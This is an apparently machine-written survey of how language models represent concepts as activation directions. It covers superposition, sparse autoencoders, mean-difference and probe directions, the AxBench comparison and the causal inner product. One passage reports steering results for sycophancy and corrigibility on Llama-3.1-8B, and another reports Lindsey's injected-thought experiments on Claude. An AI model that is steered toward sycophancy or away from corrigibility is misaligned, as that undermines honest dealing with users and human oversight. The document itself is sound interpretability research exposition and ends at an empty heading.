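# The Geometry of Concept Directions in Language Model Activations and How Context Changes Them

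## Activations, directions and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model processes text by turning it into long lists of numbers, which make up its internal state. A concept direction is a direction in the space of those lists that researchers associate with a concept, such as French text, the past tense, a refusal or the Golden Gate Bridge. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside neural networks, measure how far the internal state lies along a direction to detect the concept. They also push the state along the direction to make the output express the concept more or less. The directions usually come from averages over many texts, but the model works on one text at a time, and the surrounding words change its internal state at every position. Working out how well an average direction describes a single context takes both geometry and experiment.

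### From a sentence to a prediction

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The unfinished sentence "He is the" has three. The model has a learned vector of d numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and it starts from the embeddings of these three tokens. A stack of layers then modifies them. In the usual picture of this process, from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back, so at any depth the residual stream is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. It holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. The vector at one position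 after one layer is called an activation.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention brings context into an activation by carrying information from one position to another. In a model that generates text, it carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP works on each position separately. For example, the embedding of "the" is identical in "He is the" and "She is the", but a few layers up the activations at "the" differ because attention has brought in information about the pronoun.

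The prediction comes from the last position. For every token y in the vocabulary the model has an unembedding vector u(y). The dot product of the final activation a with u(y), after a rescaling step, is a number called the logit of y. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities:

P(y) = exp(a · u(y)) / Σ exp(a · u(y′)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sentence with "king" and "queen" as the candidate next words. If "king" has a logit of 5 and "queen" a logit of 3, "king" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as "queen", whatever the other logits are.

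Researchers look for directions that stand for concepts, rather than single numbers in the list, because nothing in the architecture makes any one number special. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that rotating the whole residual stream, and rotating the weights that read from it and write to it to match, would give a model with exactly the same behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a concept to correspond to, say, the 517th number.

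### Dot products, centroids, probes and steering

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (3, 4) and (2, 0), it is 3·2 + 4·0 = 6. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, here 6 / (5·2) = 0.6. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The projection of (3, 4) onto (2, 0) is the part of (3, 4) that lies along the direction of (2, 0), which is (3, 0).

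A centroid is an average of activations. For example, the centroid of (3, 4) and (1, 2) is (2, 3). A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from activations. A linear probe takes the dot product of an activation with a fixed vector and compares the result with a threshold. With the vector (1, 0) and the threshold 2, the probe detects the concept in (3, 4), which scores 3, but not in (1, 2), which scores 1. Steering means changing activations while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple of a direction. Adding 2·(1, 0) to (1, 2) gives (3, 2), which scores 3, so the same probe now detects the concept. The probe's result does not show whether the model's output also changes.

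### Room for many directions

At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can all be perpendicular to one another, but this limit doesn't apply if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. The difference matters for language models because a few thousand perpendicular directions seem far too few for everything a model has to represent.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the standard calculation for two vectors whose d entries are each +1/√d or −1/√d at random. Each vector has length 1, so their dot product is their cosine similarity. Each pair of matching entries contributes +1/d or −1/d with equal chance, so the cosine is the average of d fair coin flips counted as +1 or −1. This average has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, as does the cosine between two unit vectors in uniformly random directions. The standard deviation is 0.71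 at d = 2 and 1/64, or about 0.016, at d = 4096, a common size, where two random directions are nearly always within three degrees of perpendicular.

The same paper shows that, among m random vectors of this kind, the chance that at least one pair has a cosine beyond ±μ is at most m²·exp(−dμ²/2). When this bound is below 1, some set of m vectors without any such pair must exist. For d = 4096 and μ = 0.1, this means that about 28,000 directions can all be at least 84 degrees apart. For μ = 0.2 (78 degrees), the number rises to about 6 × 10¹⁷.

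Because random directions are nearly perpendicular, a right angle between two concept directions is weak evidence that the model has learned to separate the concepts. Lee and colleagues report that later work weakened some well-known claims about perpendicular concepts for this reason. A cosine of 0.3 is much harder to attribute to chance, since it would be nineteen standard deviations from the mean for random directions at d = 4096. That figure may overstate how unlikely such a cosine is, because real activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions, and chance cosines are larger when the vectors share a smaller space.

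### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized the term. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network keeps track of, though the paper discusses three definitions without firmly adopting any. Superposition causes interference. When two features' directions are not quite perpendicular, the presence of one looks like a faint presence of the other. This rarely happens if features are sparse, meaning that only a few of them are active on any one input.

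The evidence came from very small networks. Elhage and colleagues made artificial inputs in which each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructed them, with a final step (a ReLU) that replaces negative numbers with zero. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were never zero, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

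The pentagon shows why the ReLU matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and −0.81 to the readings of the other two directions. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias can remove most of the 0.31. Without the ReLU, the network never went into superposition, however sparse the features were. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls it very unclear what carries over from toy networks to real ones.

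If activations in a large model are sums of a few directions from a very long list, it should be possible to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to do this. Its encoder computes one number per dictionary entry, typically a dot product with the activation plus a bias, and sets most of these numbers to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining number by that entry's direction and adds the results. Training brings this sum close to the original activation while keeping the number of active entries small. Researchers then look at the texts on which an entry is active and try to name it. The best-known example, which Lee and colleagues cite, is an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased this entry's value, the model wrote more about the bridge.

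Researchers dispute whether the entries are real constituents of the model or partly products of the method, because SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn different entries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports more stability than this suggests. Its SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 entries, and about 70% of the entries in those with 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE. Pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their entries, while principal component analysis, a classical method, mostly gave 0% and never more than 15%. Both models in the study were embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so the figures may not hold for the residual stream of a model that writes text.

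### The hypothesis and its separate claims

The linear representation hypothesis, in plain words, is that a model represents a concept as a direction, and represents how strongly the concept is present by how far the activation goes along it. For many concepts at once, Peng and colleagues write the activation f(x) for a text x as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M,

where each aᵢ is a direction and each zᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature in the text. Their example is a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal in a Wimbledon final. The strengths for tennis, for each of the two players, for England and for a one-sided result would be above zero, and nearly all others would be zero.

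The idea that models represent concepts as directions is older than transformers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of a small network, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector near "queen". Such analogies often failed, though. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test but under 30% on a larger one. The name "linear representation hypothesis" spread after *Toy Models of Superposition*. The survey counts 2 new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

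There is also reason to expect linearity because most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear. If a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer needs only one dot product to detect it. But researchers have found exceptions, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle, and few people now defend the version of the hypothesis in which every feature is a straight direction.

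What remains is less a single hypothesis than a bundle of claims:

- Detection: a linear probe along some direction can tell whether the concept is present.
- Steering: adding the direction to an activation changes the model's output in the way the concept would suggest.
- Additivity: when several features are present, their contributions simply add up.
- Constancy: the direction for a concept is the same in every context.

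Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, although papers often switch between them without comment. Formal versions of the hypothesis link some of them under extra assumptions.

A direction that detects a concept may not steer the model. Suppose the second number in an activation is always a copy of the first, and later layers read only the first. A probe on the second number will be perfect, but adding to that number will do nothing. Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a model forms a representation, which probes can test, and whether the model uses it, which takes an intervention to test. Detection can also depend on how the researcher defines the concept. In a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear probes on the same activations reached only 62 to 75% accuracy for black against white pieces but 99% for "mine" against "yours".

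Even when features add linearly, the best vector for detecting a feature can differ from the vector that adds it, as Garg and colleagues show with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). A happy text with no cat in it then has a dot product of 0.6 with the "cat" direction, which wrongly indicates a cat. The vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with "cat" and 0 with "happy", so it detects "cat" correctly whether or not the text is happy. This vector is 37 degrees away from the one that adds "cat". SAEs likewise have separate encoder and decoder vectors for each entry, and there need not be a single "true" one. Garg and colleagues also show that reading features linearly can require more dimensions. If at most k features are active at once, the number of dimensions has to grow roughly with k² for dot products to recover them,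 but only with k if any decoding method is allowed.

The layer matters too. Most of the theory that derives linear structure applies to the final layer, just before the unembedding, while probing and steering experiments tend to work best in the middle of the network. One study of six concepts found that layer 15 of 28 was the most effective. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. That seems right, especially for claims about constancy, because the choice of dataset determines which contexts are tested.

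Constancy is easy to miss because it is built into the notation: in the formula above, only the strengths zᵢ depend on the text x, while the directions aᵢ are fixed. Features could add up within news reports and within poems even if their directions differed between the two genres. For example, a concept could move the activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in news reports and to (1, −1) in poems. These shifts are perpendicular, and their average, (1, 0), matches neither of them, but a probe along (1, 0) would still detect the concept without error in both genres.

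## Centroids and the mean-difference direction

In the example of news reports and poems, the direction (1, 0) is a mean difference, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, pooled over both genres. Researchers also call it difference-in-means or DiffMean, and use it to detect concepts and for steering. It requires no training and only a few dozen examples. The result depends on several choices, including which texts count as "without the concept".

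### The procedure

The first step is to collect texts with the concept and texts without it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a 2026 overview and study of steering methods, describes two common ways to do this. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts, while Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) uses many pairs and averages the differences between their activations. Pairing helps because the two texts in a pair can be alike in everything except the concept. It doesn't change the arithmetic, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

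Researchers usually label the texts for the concept themselves, but they can also use the model's answers as labels. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) sorts logical arguments by whether the model classified them as valid, correctly or not, to find a direction for the model's own judgement of validity.

The next choice is the token position, since a text of a hundred tokens has a hundred activations at each layer. CAA uses the last token, where attention can gather information from the whole text. Other researchers average the activations over all the tokens of a response. In the first layers, attention has not yet moved much information between tokens, so Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, took activations at the tokens of the word they were studying.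 Researchers usually choose the layer by trial and error, computing a direction at each of several layers and keeping the one that works best.

The rest is arithmetic. If the activations with the concept are (3, 4) and (5, 2), their centroid μ₊ is (4, 3). If those without it are (1, 2) and (3, 2), their centroid μ₋ is (2, 2). The mean difference is

v = μ₊ − μ₋ = (2, 1).

Its length is √5, or about 2.24. Many researchers divide the vector by its length, as *Selective Steering* (2026) does, so that it has length 1 and the steering strength can be chosen separately. Bertolazzi and colleagues kept the original length and added or subtracted the vector once. This is a stricter test because the vector's length has to be right as well as its direction. In Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, the vector reversed nearly all of the model's judgements when applied at late layers and almost none at early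 ones.

### Locations, displacements and centring

A centroid is a location, and the difference between two centroids is the displacement from one to the other. If every activation moved by the same vector, both centroids would move by that vector and their difference would stay the same.

Suppose the activations for "hot" average (10, 1) and those for "cold" average (10, −1). The "hot" centroid minus the "cold" centroid is (0, 2), and adding this difference to the "cold" centroid gives the "hot" one. Adding the "hot" centroid itself to the "cold" one would instead give (20, 0), where the second number is halfway between hot and cold and the first is twice its usual value.

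The shared 10 also distorts angles. The cosine similarity of (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 0.98, which makes the two opposites look almost identical. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), from both changes the cosine to −1. This step, called centring, is necessary because the activations of real models aren't centred on zero. Wybitul and colleagues describe a word's activation as a component that all words share plus one specific to that word, and point out that the shared component dominates cosines between uncentred activations.

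Mean differences need no separate centring, because the shared component is in both centroids and cancels, so the angles between mean differences can be informative as they are. Bertolazzi and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.53 to 0.64 between the direction for "this argument is valid" and the direction for "this statement is true". The average cosines between the validity direction and the directions for two control concepts were between −0.17 and 0.13. The similarity between validity and truth also affected behaviour, as adding the truth direction changed the models' judgements of validity.

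### What to compare with

The comparison set can determine which concept the direction represents. Suppose activations have three coordinates, one each for "royal", "female" and "person", so that "queen" is (1, 1, 1), "king" is (1, 0, 1), "woman" is (0, 1, 1) and the average household object is (0, 0, 0). "Queen" minus "king" is (0, 1, 0), the direction for "female". "Queen" minus "woman" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "royal", which is perpendicular to the "female" direction. "Queen" minus the average object is (1, 1, 1), which combines all three concepts.

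In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used both kinds of comparison on Anthropic's Claude models. For some concepts, he subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for another that differed in one important respect. He made an "all caps" vector, for example, from a prompt in capital letters and a control prompt. Such pairs are hard to construct consistently for many concepts, so he used single words for his main experiments. He prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a word, recorded the activation at the last token before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 baseline words, both concrete (desks, gondolas) and abstract (justice, patience).

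Wybitul and colleagues adopted the 100-word baseline because pairs of prompts can introduce incidental differences in wording. For instance, "I talk about weddings" and "I don't talk about weddings" differ in negation as well as in how much they are about weddings. Wybitul and colleagues also provided some evidence that the resulting vectors represent the word's content. They generated images whose activations in Gemma 3 4B pointed in the same direction as a word's vector, and asked GPT-5 to guess what the images showed. Even at layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals when told to expect an animal.

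One drawback of the baseline is that the resulting vector has no clear opposite. Reversing "queen" minus "king" gives the direction from female to male, but reversing "queen" minus the average of 100 assorted words gives a direction with no particular meaning. When Lindsey injected reversed vectors, the words the model reported detecting had no discernible pattern.

Researchers who have no natural set of negatives sometimes subtract the average of the whole dataset, positives included. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) calls this a common heuristic. It changes less than one might expect. If a fraction p of the examples are positive, the overall mean is pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋, so

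μ₊ − μ_all = (1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋).

Subtracting the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the positive examples gives the same direction as subtracting the mean of the other examples, but a shorter vector. The direction therefore depends on which other examples the dataset contains. If they differ from the positives in topic or style as well as in the concept, the direction will include those differences too.

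A neutral comparison set can also leave in an effect that many concepts share. Suppose a researcher makes one vector from instructions to reason by an ethical theory and another from instructions to reason by its rival, and subtracts the mean activation on the same neutral text from both. Each vector may then partly represent "follow an instruction about ethics". *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) therefore tests each vector against the one for the competing theory, which is a stronger control than a random vector because a random vector lacks the shared effect. Subtracting one theory's vector from the other's cancels the neutral mean and whatever the two sets of instructions have in common.

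### Does the baseline change what a model reports?

Lindsey's main experiment shows why the choice of baseline can affect conclusions about a model. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, added a concept vector to the residual stream, and asked whether it noticed anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

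The experiment used the same baseline list of words for all fifty vectors, so it doesn't show whether the model would give the same reports with a different list. Reports that changed with the list would be partly a product of it. If the reports stayed the same, the vectors made with different lists presumably share something, and it would be worth testing whether that shared part is the concept.

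Replacing one baseline with another adds the same vector, the difference between the two averages, to every concept vector. This change might be small for two random lists of 100 words. If the word-specific components are equally long and perpendicular to one another, an average of 100 of them is a tenth as long as one of them, and the two versions of a concept vector are about 8 degrees apart. Longer random lists would make this angle smaller. But the averages of a list of verbs and a list of household objects would not converge, however long the lists were.

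Most of Lindsey's baseline words are concrete nouns, so a vector for "peace" probably includes a component for "abstract rather than concrete". Opus 4.1 was best at recognising abstract nouns, and the baseline could have contributed to that.

Detecting an injection may depend less on the baseline than identifying the injected concept does. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models and found that the models could detect an anomaly even when they could not reliably identify the concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Lindsey's controls partly fit this finding. Reversed vectors worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength, and Opus 4.1 detected random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, though only at a much higher strength.

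### Mean difference and linear probes

A mean difference can also serve as the vector of a linear probe. But it ignores how much the activations vary within each class, and a trained probe can make use of that. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method, uses the direction

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much the activations in each class vary along each dimension and how these variations go together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to noisy dimensions. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, the result points the same way as the mean difference if both classes vary equally in all directions.

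Suppose the centroids differ by (1, 1) and, within each class, the two numbers vary independently, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 9. Then w = (1, 1/9), which is about 39 degrees from the mean-difference direction. The concept shifts both numbers by the same amount, but the second is a much less reliable sign of it, so w gives it less weight.

We can compare the two directions as detectors by assuming that both classes are equally common and normally distributed, and putting the threshold midway between the centroids. Along the mean difference, (1, 1), the centroids are 2 apart and the standard deviation is √10, or 3.16. The threshold is therefore 0.32 standard deviations from each centroid, and the accuracy is about 62%. Along (1, 1/9), the centroids are 1.11 apart and the standard deviation is 1.05, so the threshold is 0.53 standard deviations from each centroid and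 the accuracy is about 70%, the highest any linear probe can reach here.

In practice, researchers most often train a probe by logistic regression, which adjusts a vector and a threshold until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that, for normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression has the same direction as the discriminant in the limit of unlimited data. The paper also connects the discriminant to the mean difference by a family of directions,

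w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is the discriminant, and as λ grows it turns toward the mean difference. In the example, setting λ to the average variance, 5, gives a direction 22 degrees from the mean difference, with an accuracy of 67%. Some adjustment of this kind is often unavoidable. When there are fewer activations than dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the plain discriminant is undefined.

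### Why the better detector may steer worse

In the example, adding (1, 1) moves the cloud of negative activations exactly onto the positive cloud. No multiple of the discriminant direction, (1, 1/9), does this. Adding it once corrects the first number but leaves the second 0.89 too low, and adding it nine times corrects the second but leaves the first eight standard deviations too high. The discriminant gives the second number little weight because it is noisy, even though the concept changes it as much as the first. If later layers read the concept from the second number, adding the probe's direction will hardly affect them.

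*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) makes a similar case for the mean difference. It considers an ideal situation in which adding one fixed vector turns every negative activation into its positive counterpart. The mean difference recovers this vector. A classifier may find roughly the right direction, but its vector can be much too short. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance, may give a different direction.

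There is an argument on the other side, though. Moving the average to the right place is only one possible aim, and *WAQS* (2026) derives a steering vector for activations in two normally distributed classes that depends on their covariances. For an activation x it is, up to a constant,

Σ₊⁻¹(μ₊ − x) − Σ₋⁻¹(μ₋ − x),

a pull toward the positive centroid and a push away from the negative one. When the two covariances are equal, x drops out and the discriminant direction remains. When they differ, a fixed mean difference can leave many negative activations far from the positive cluster.

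In the example, a step of length 1 along the discriminant raises the classifier's log-odds 28% more than an equal step along the mean difference. But researchers fitted that classifier, and the model's later layers may respond differently. Researchers therefore have to measure how strongly the model's output responds to each direction.

### The AxBench comparison

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the largest direct comparison. They took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE entries for two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and tested a dozen methods at two layers of each model. Each concept had 72 positive and 72 negative training examples. In the positive examples, GPT-4o-mini answered an instruction and worked the concept into its response. The negative examples were ordinary responses from the Gemma model.

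The detection test used new texts, including some difficult negatives in which a related word had a different sense. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers changed its activations. A language model then gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, choosing the best one on half of the instructions and evaluating it on the other half.

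| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry that best separates the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

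These are averages over the two models and their layers. The mean difference and the linear probe were equally good at detection, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high for steering. Using the training data to choose the SAE entry greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Both results support the view that detection accuracy is a poor guide to steering. The mean difference was still far behind prompting at steering. It steered better from the earlier layer in both models, scoring 0.297 against 0.178 in the smaller model and 0.322 against 0.158 in the larger.

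The high detection scores are less impressive given that a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, which suggests that vocabulary alone was enough to identify the concept in most of the texts. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the positive texts while Gemma wrote the negative ones, so the mean difference for every concept may partly reflect the difference between the two models' styles.

Scale might also explain part of the gap in steering between the mean difference and the probe. Wu and colleagues gave both vectors length 1, then multiplied each by the highest detection score its direction reached on the test texts. A probe that favours directions with little variation could have a lower maximum score, which would make its steering weaker, although the range of 14 strengths should make up for some of this.

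### Later work on AxBench

Several later papers revisit the benchmark. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims in its full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, and it selects the steering strength separately for each combination of SAE entry and label. Wu and colleagues had already acknowledged that poor labels partly caused the SAEs' low scores, since automatic labelling tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the benchmark's concepts as often too fine-grained and not organised by domain or level of detail.

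In the original comparison, prompting had the highest steering score at layer 20 of both models. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that training changes in activations to imitate the effect of a prompt scored higher than prompting at that layer in both models. The score improved because the responses expressed the concept more strongly, but in the smaller model they also became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

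*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reran the benchmark on Gemma-2-2B and found that a "shift adapter", a trained shift of the activations, steered almost as well as LoRA. The mean difference's disadvantage may therefore come more from how researchers obtain the vector than from any general weakness of shifting activations. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) keeps the 500 concepts but changes the comparison set. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes both responses in each of 72 pairs, and both answer the same instruction, so the mean difference no longer includes a difference in authorship.

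### Filtering concept vectors with SAEs

Even with a good comparison set, a few dozen examples will differ in ways unrelated to the concept. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this noise with an SAE. They ran every activation through the SAE and scored each dictionary entry by the absolute difference between its average values in the two sets, divided by the sum of its variances in those sets. This is essentially the discriminant's weighting applied to one entry at a time. They then multiplied the values of the k highest-scoring entries by a factor m, turned the result back into activations, and computed the mean difference or trained a probe on those activations.

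They also added back the part of each activation that the SAE had failed to reproduce. For the mean difference, the whole procedure therefore amounts to

v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ Δaⱼdⱼ,

where the sum runs over the selected entries, Δaⱼ is the difference in an entry's average value between the two sets, and dⱼ is its decoder direction. So the method doesn't remove any noise from v. It makes the selected part larger, by a factor of 10 to 100 in the experiments, and the noise becomes smaller in proportion. Another method, which *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses as a baseline, does discard the rest: it keeps the entries with the largest positive and negative differences and sets all others to zero.

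Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts on Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 prompts for each. They measured how much steering increased the share of responses with the intended behaviour, in percentage points:

| Concept | Mean difference | With SAE | Linear probe | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 | 10 | 22 |
| Corrigibility | 28 | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| Myopic reward | 12 | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| Amazon reviews | 38 | 44 | 18 | 22 |
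| Political speech | 20 | 36 | 12 | 22 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 2 | −2 | 8 |

The SAE step helped in all twelve comparisons. The average rose from 19 to 26 points for the mean difference and from 10 to 19 for the probe, so the filtered probe matched the unfiltered mean difference. The abstract reports gains of 4 to 16%, but the gain for corrigibility with the mean difference was 2 points. With 50 prompts, one response is worth 2 points, so most of the gains for the mean difference come from three responses or fewer. The SAE step also requires tuning k and m, which the plain mean difference doesn't have. The researchers tried seven values of k and five of m on this model and found no simple relationship between these values and success.

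To check whether the choice of entries mattered, Zhao and colleagues also amplified entries outside the selected group and trained probes on the result. Steering usually became less successful, but sometimes it worked about as well as before. They suggest that an SAE can spread one concept over several entries, some of which fall outside the top k.

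## Directions for detecting a concept and directions for changing it

In AxBench, the linear probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did but steered much worse. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives a mathematical account in which a concept has one direction for measuring it and another for changing it, which makes such a gap unsurprising. The account applies to the final activation, where the softmax formula determines how any change affects the output.

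### Two directions for one concept

The sum in the softmax formula is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare the probabilities of two tokens. With a for the final activation and u for unembedding vectors, as before, this leaves

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = a · (u(queen) − u(king)).

The dot product of an activation a with the difference between the unembedding vectors for "queen" and "king" measures how strongly the model prefers "queen" to "king" in any context. Park and colleagues call two words that differ only in the concept of interest a counterfactual pair. A concept has an unembedding direction w if the differences for all its pairs are positive multiples of w, so that "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man". The dot product a · w then gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. This direction for measuring the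 concept can differ from the direction of a trained probe. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French might partly detect men, but w wouldn't, because it comes only from pairs of words.

The direction for intervention, v, is a difference between contexts. "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" lead to different odds for male and female words, but should lead to the same odds for English and French words. Gender and language are causally separable, which means that they can vary freely, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable, because a word can't make both changes at once. Adding v to an activation must raise the odds of its own concept and leave the odds of every causally separable concept unchanged. For a concept W and any concept Z that is causally separable from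 it, this means

v_W · w_W > 0 and v_W · w_Z = 0.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, calls these two requirements activation and selectivity, and says they must hold in every context. Constancy across contexts is therefore part of the paper's definition of a linear representation rather than a proven result.

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of four words, with unembedding vectors u(king) = (0, 0), u(queen) = (1, 0), u(roi) = (1, 1) and u(reine) = (2, 1). The unembedding direction for gender is (1, 0) in both English and French, and the direction for language is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "roi" over "king" by 1 each, so it changes language as well as gender. Adding (1, −1) changes gender by the same amount but doesn't change language, because its dot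 product with (1, 1) is 0. The direction that measures gender, (1, 0), is therefore 45 degrees from the direction that changes only gender, (1, −1).

### Angles depend on the coordinates

If the unembedding directions for gender and language were perpendicular in this example, the gender direction could serve both purposes. But the angle between them depends on a choice of coordinates that has no effect on the output. Take any invertible matrix A, and replace every unembedding vector u with Au and every final activation a with (A⁻¹)ᵀa. The logits stay the same, because

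((A⁻¹)ᵀa) · (Au) = aᵀA⁻¹Au = a · u.

For example, let A change (x, y) to (x − y, y). The matching change for activations is from (x, y) to (x, x + y), so the activation (−1, −1) becomes (−1, −2). The four words then have these logits and probabilities, before and after the change:

| Word | Old vector | New vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 64% |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 | 24% |
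| roi | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | −2 | 9% |
| reine | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | −3 | 3% |

The angle between the unembedding directions for gender and language has changed from 45 to 90 degrees. The intervention direction for gender has changed from (1, −1) to (1, 0), so it now coincides with the measurement direction. Other matrices would give different angles. The training objective depends only on the model's output probabilities, so it can't favour one of these versions over another.

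The model's predictions therefore don't determine the ordinary cosine between two concept directions. Interpreting angles requires choosing an inner product, which generalises the dot product. The inner product of directions w and w′ is wᵀMw′, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The ordinary dot product is the case where M is the identity matrix.

### The causal inner product

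Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular, and call it a causal inner product. Multiplying a measurement direction w_W by the inner product's matrix M gives an intervention direction, because Mw_W has a positive dot product with w_W and a dot product of 0 with every w_Z, which are the conditions for v_W. This is useful because prompts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find.

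Finding M directly would require the directions of a great many concepts. Park and colleagues instead use the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary:

⟨w, w′⟩ = wᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ w′ and v = Cov(u)⁻¹ w.

In the original coordinates of the example, Cov(u) has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying the gender direction (1, 0) by the inverse gives (4, −4), a multiple of the intervention direction (1, −1). This formula resembles the one for the linear discriminant in the previous section, but it uses the covariance of unembedding vectors instead of activations, and it turns a detector into a displacement rather than the reverse.

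The derivation assumes that concepts are binary, that the output word reveals the value of each, that a causal inner product exists, and that there are d mutually separable concepts whose directions span the whole space. It also assumes that the readings for separable concepts are uncorrelated when a word is drawn at random from the vocabulary, regardless of how often each word occurs in text. Knowing that a word is French then gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This last assumption holds in the example because every combination of gender and language occurs once. Without "reine", all French words would be male, and the formula would put the gender and language directions at 60 degrees instead of 90.

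Even with these assumptions, d numbers in the inner product remain undetermined. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing the values.

### Tests on LLaMA-2

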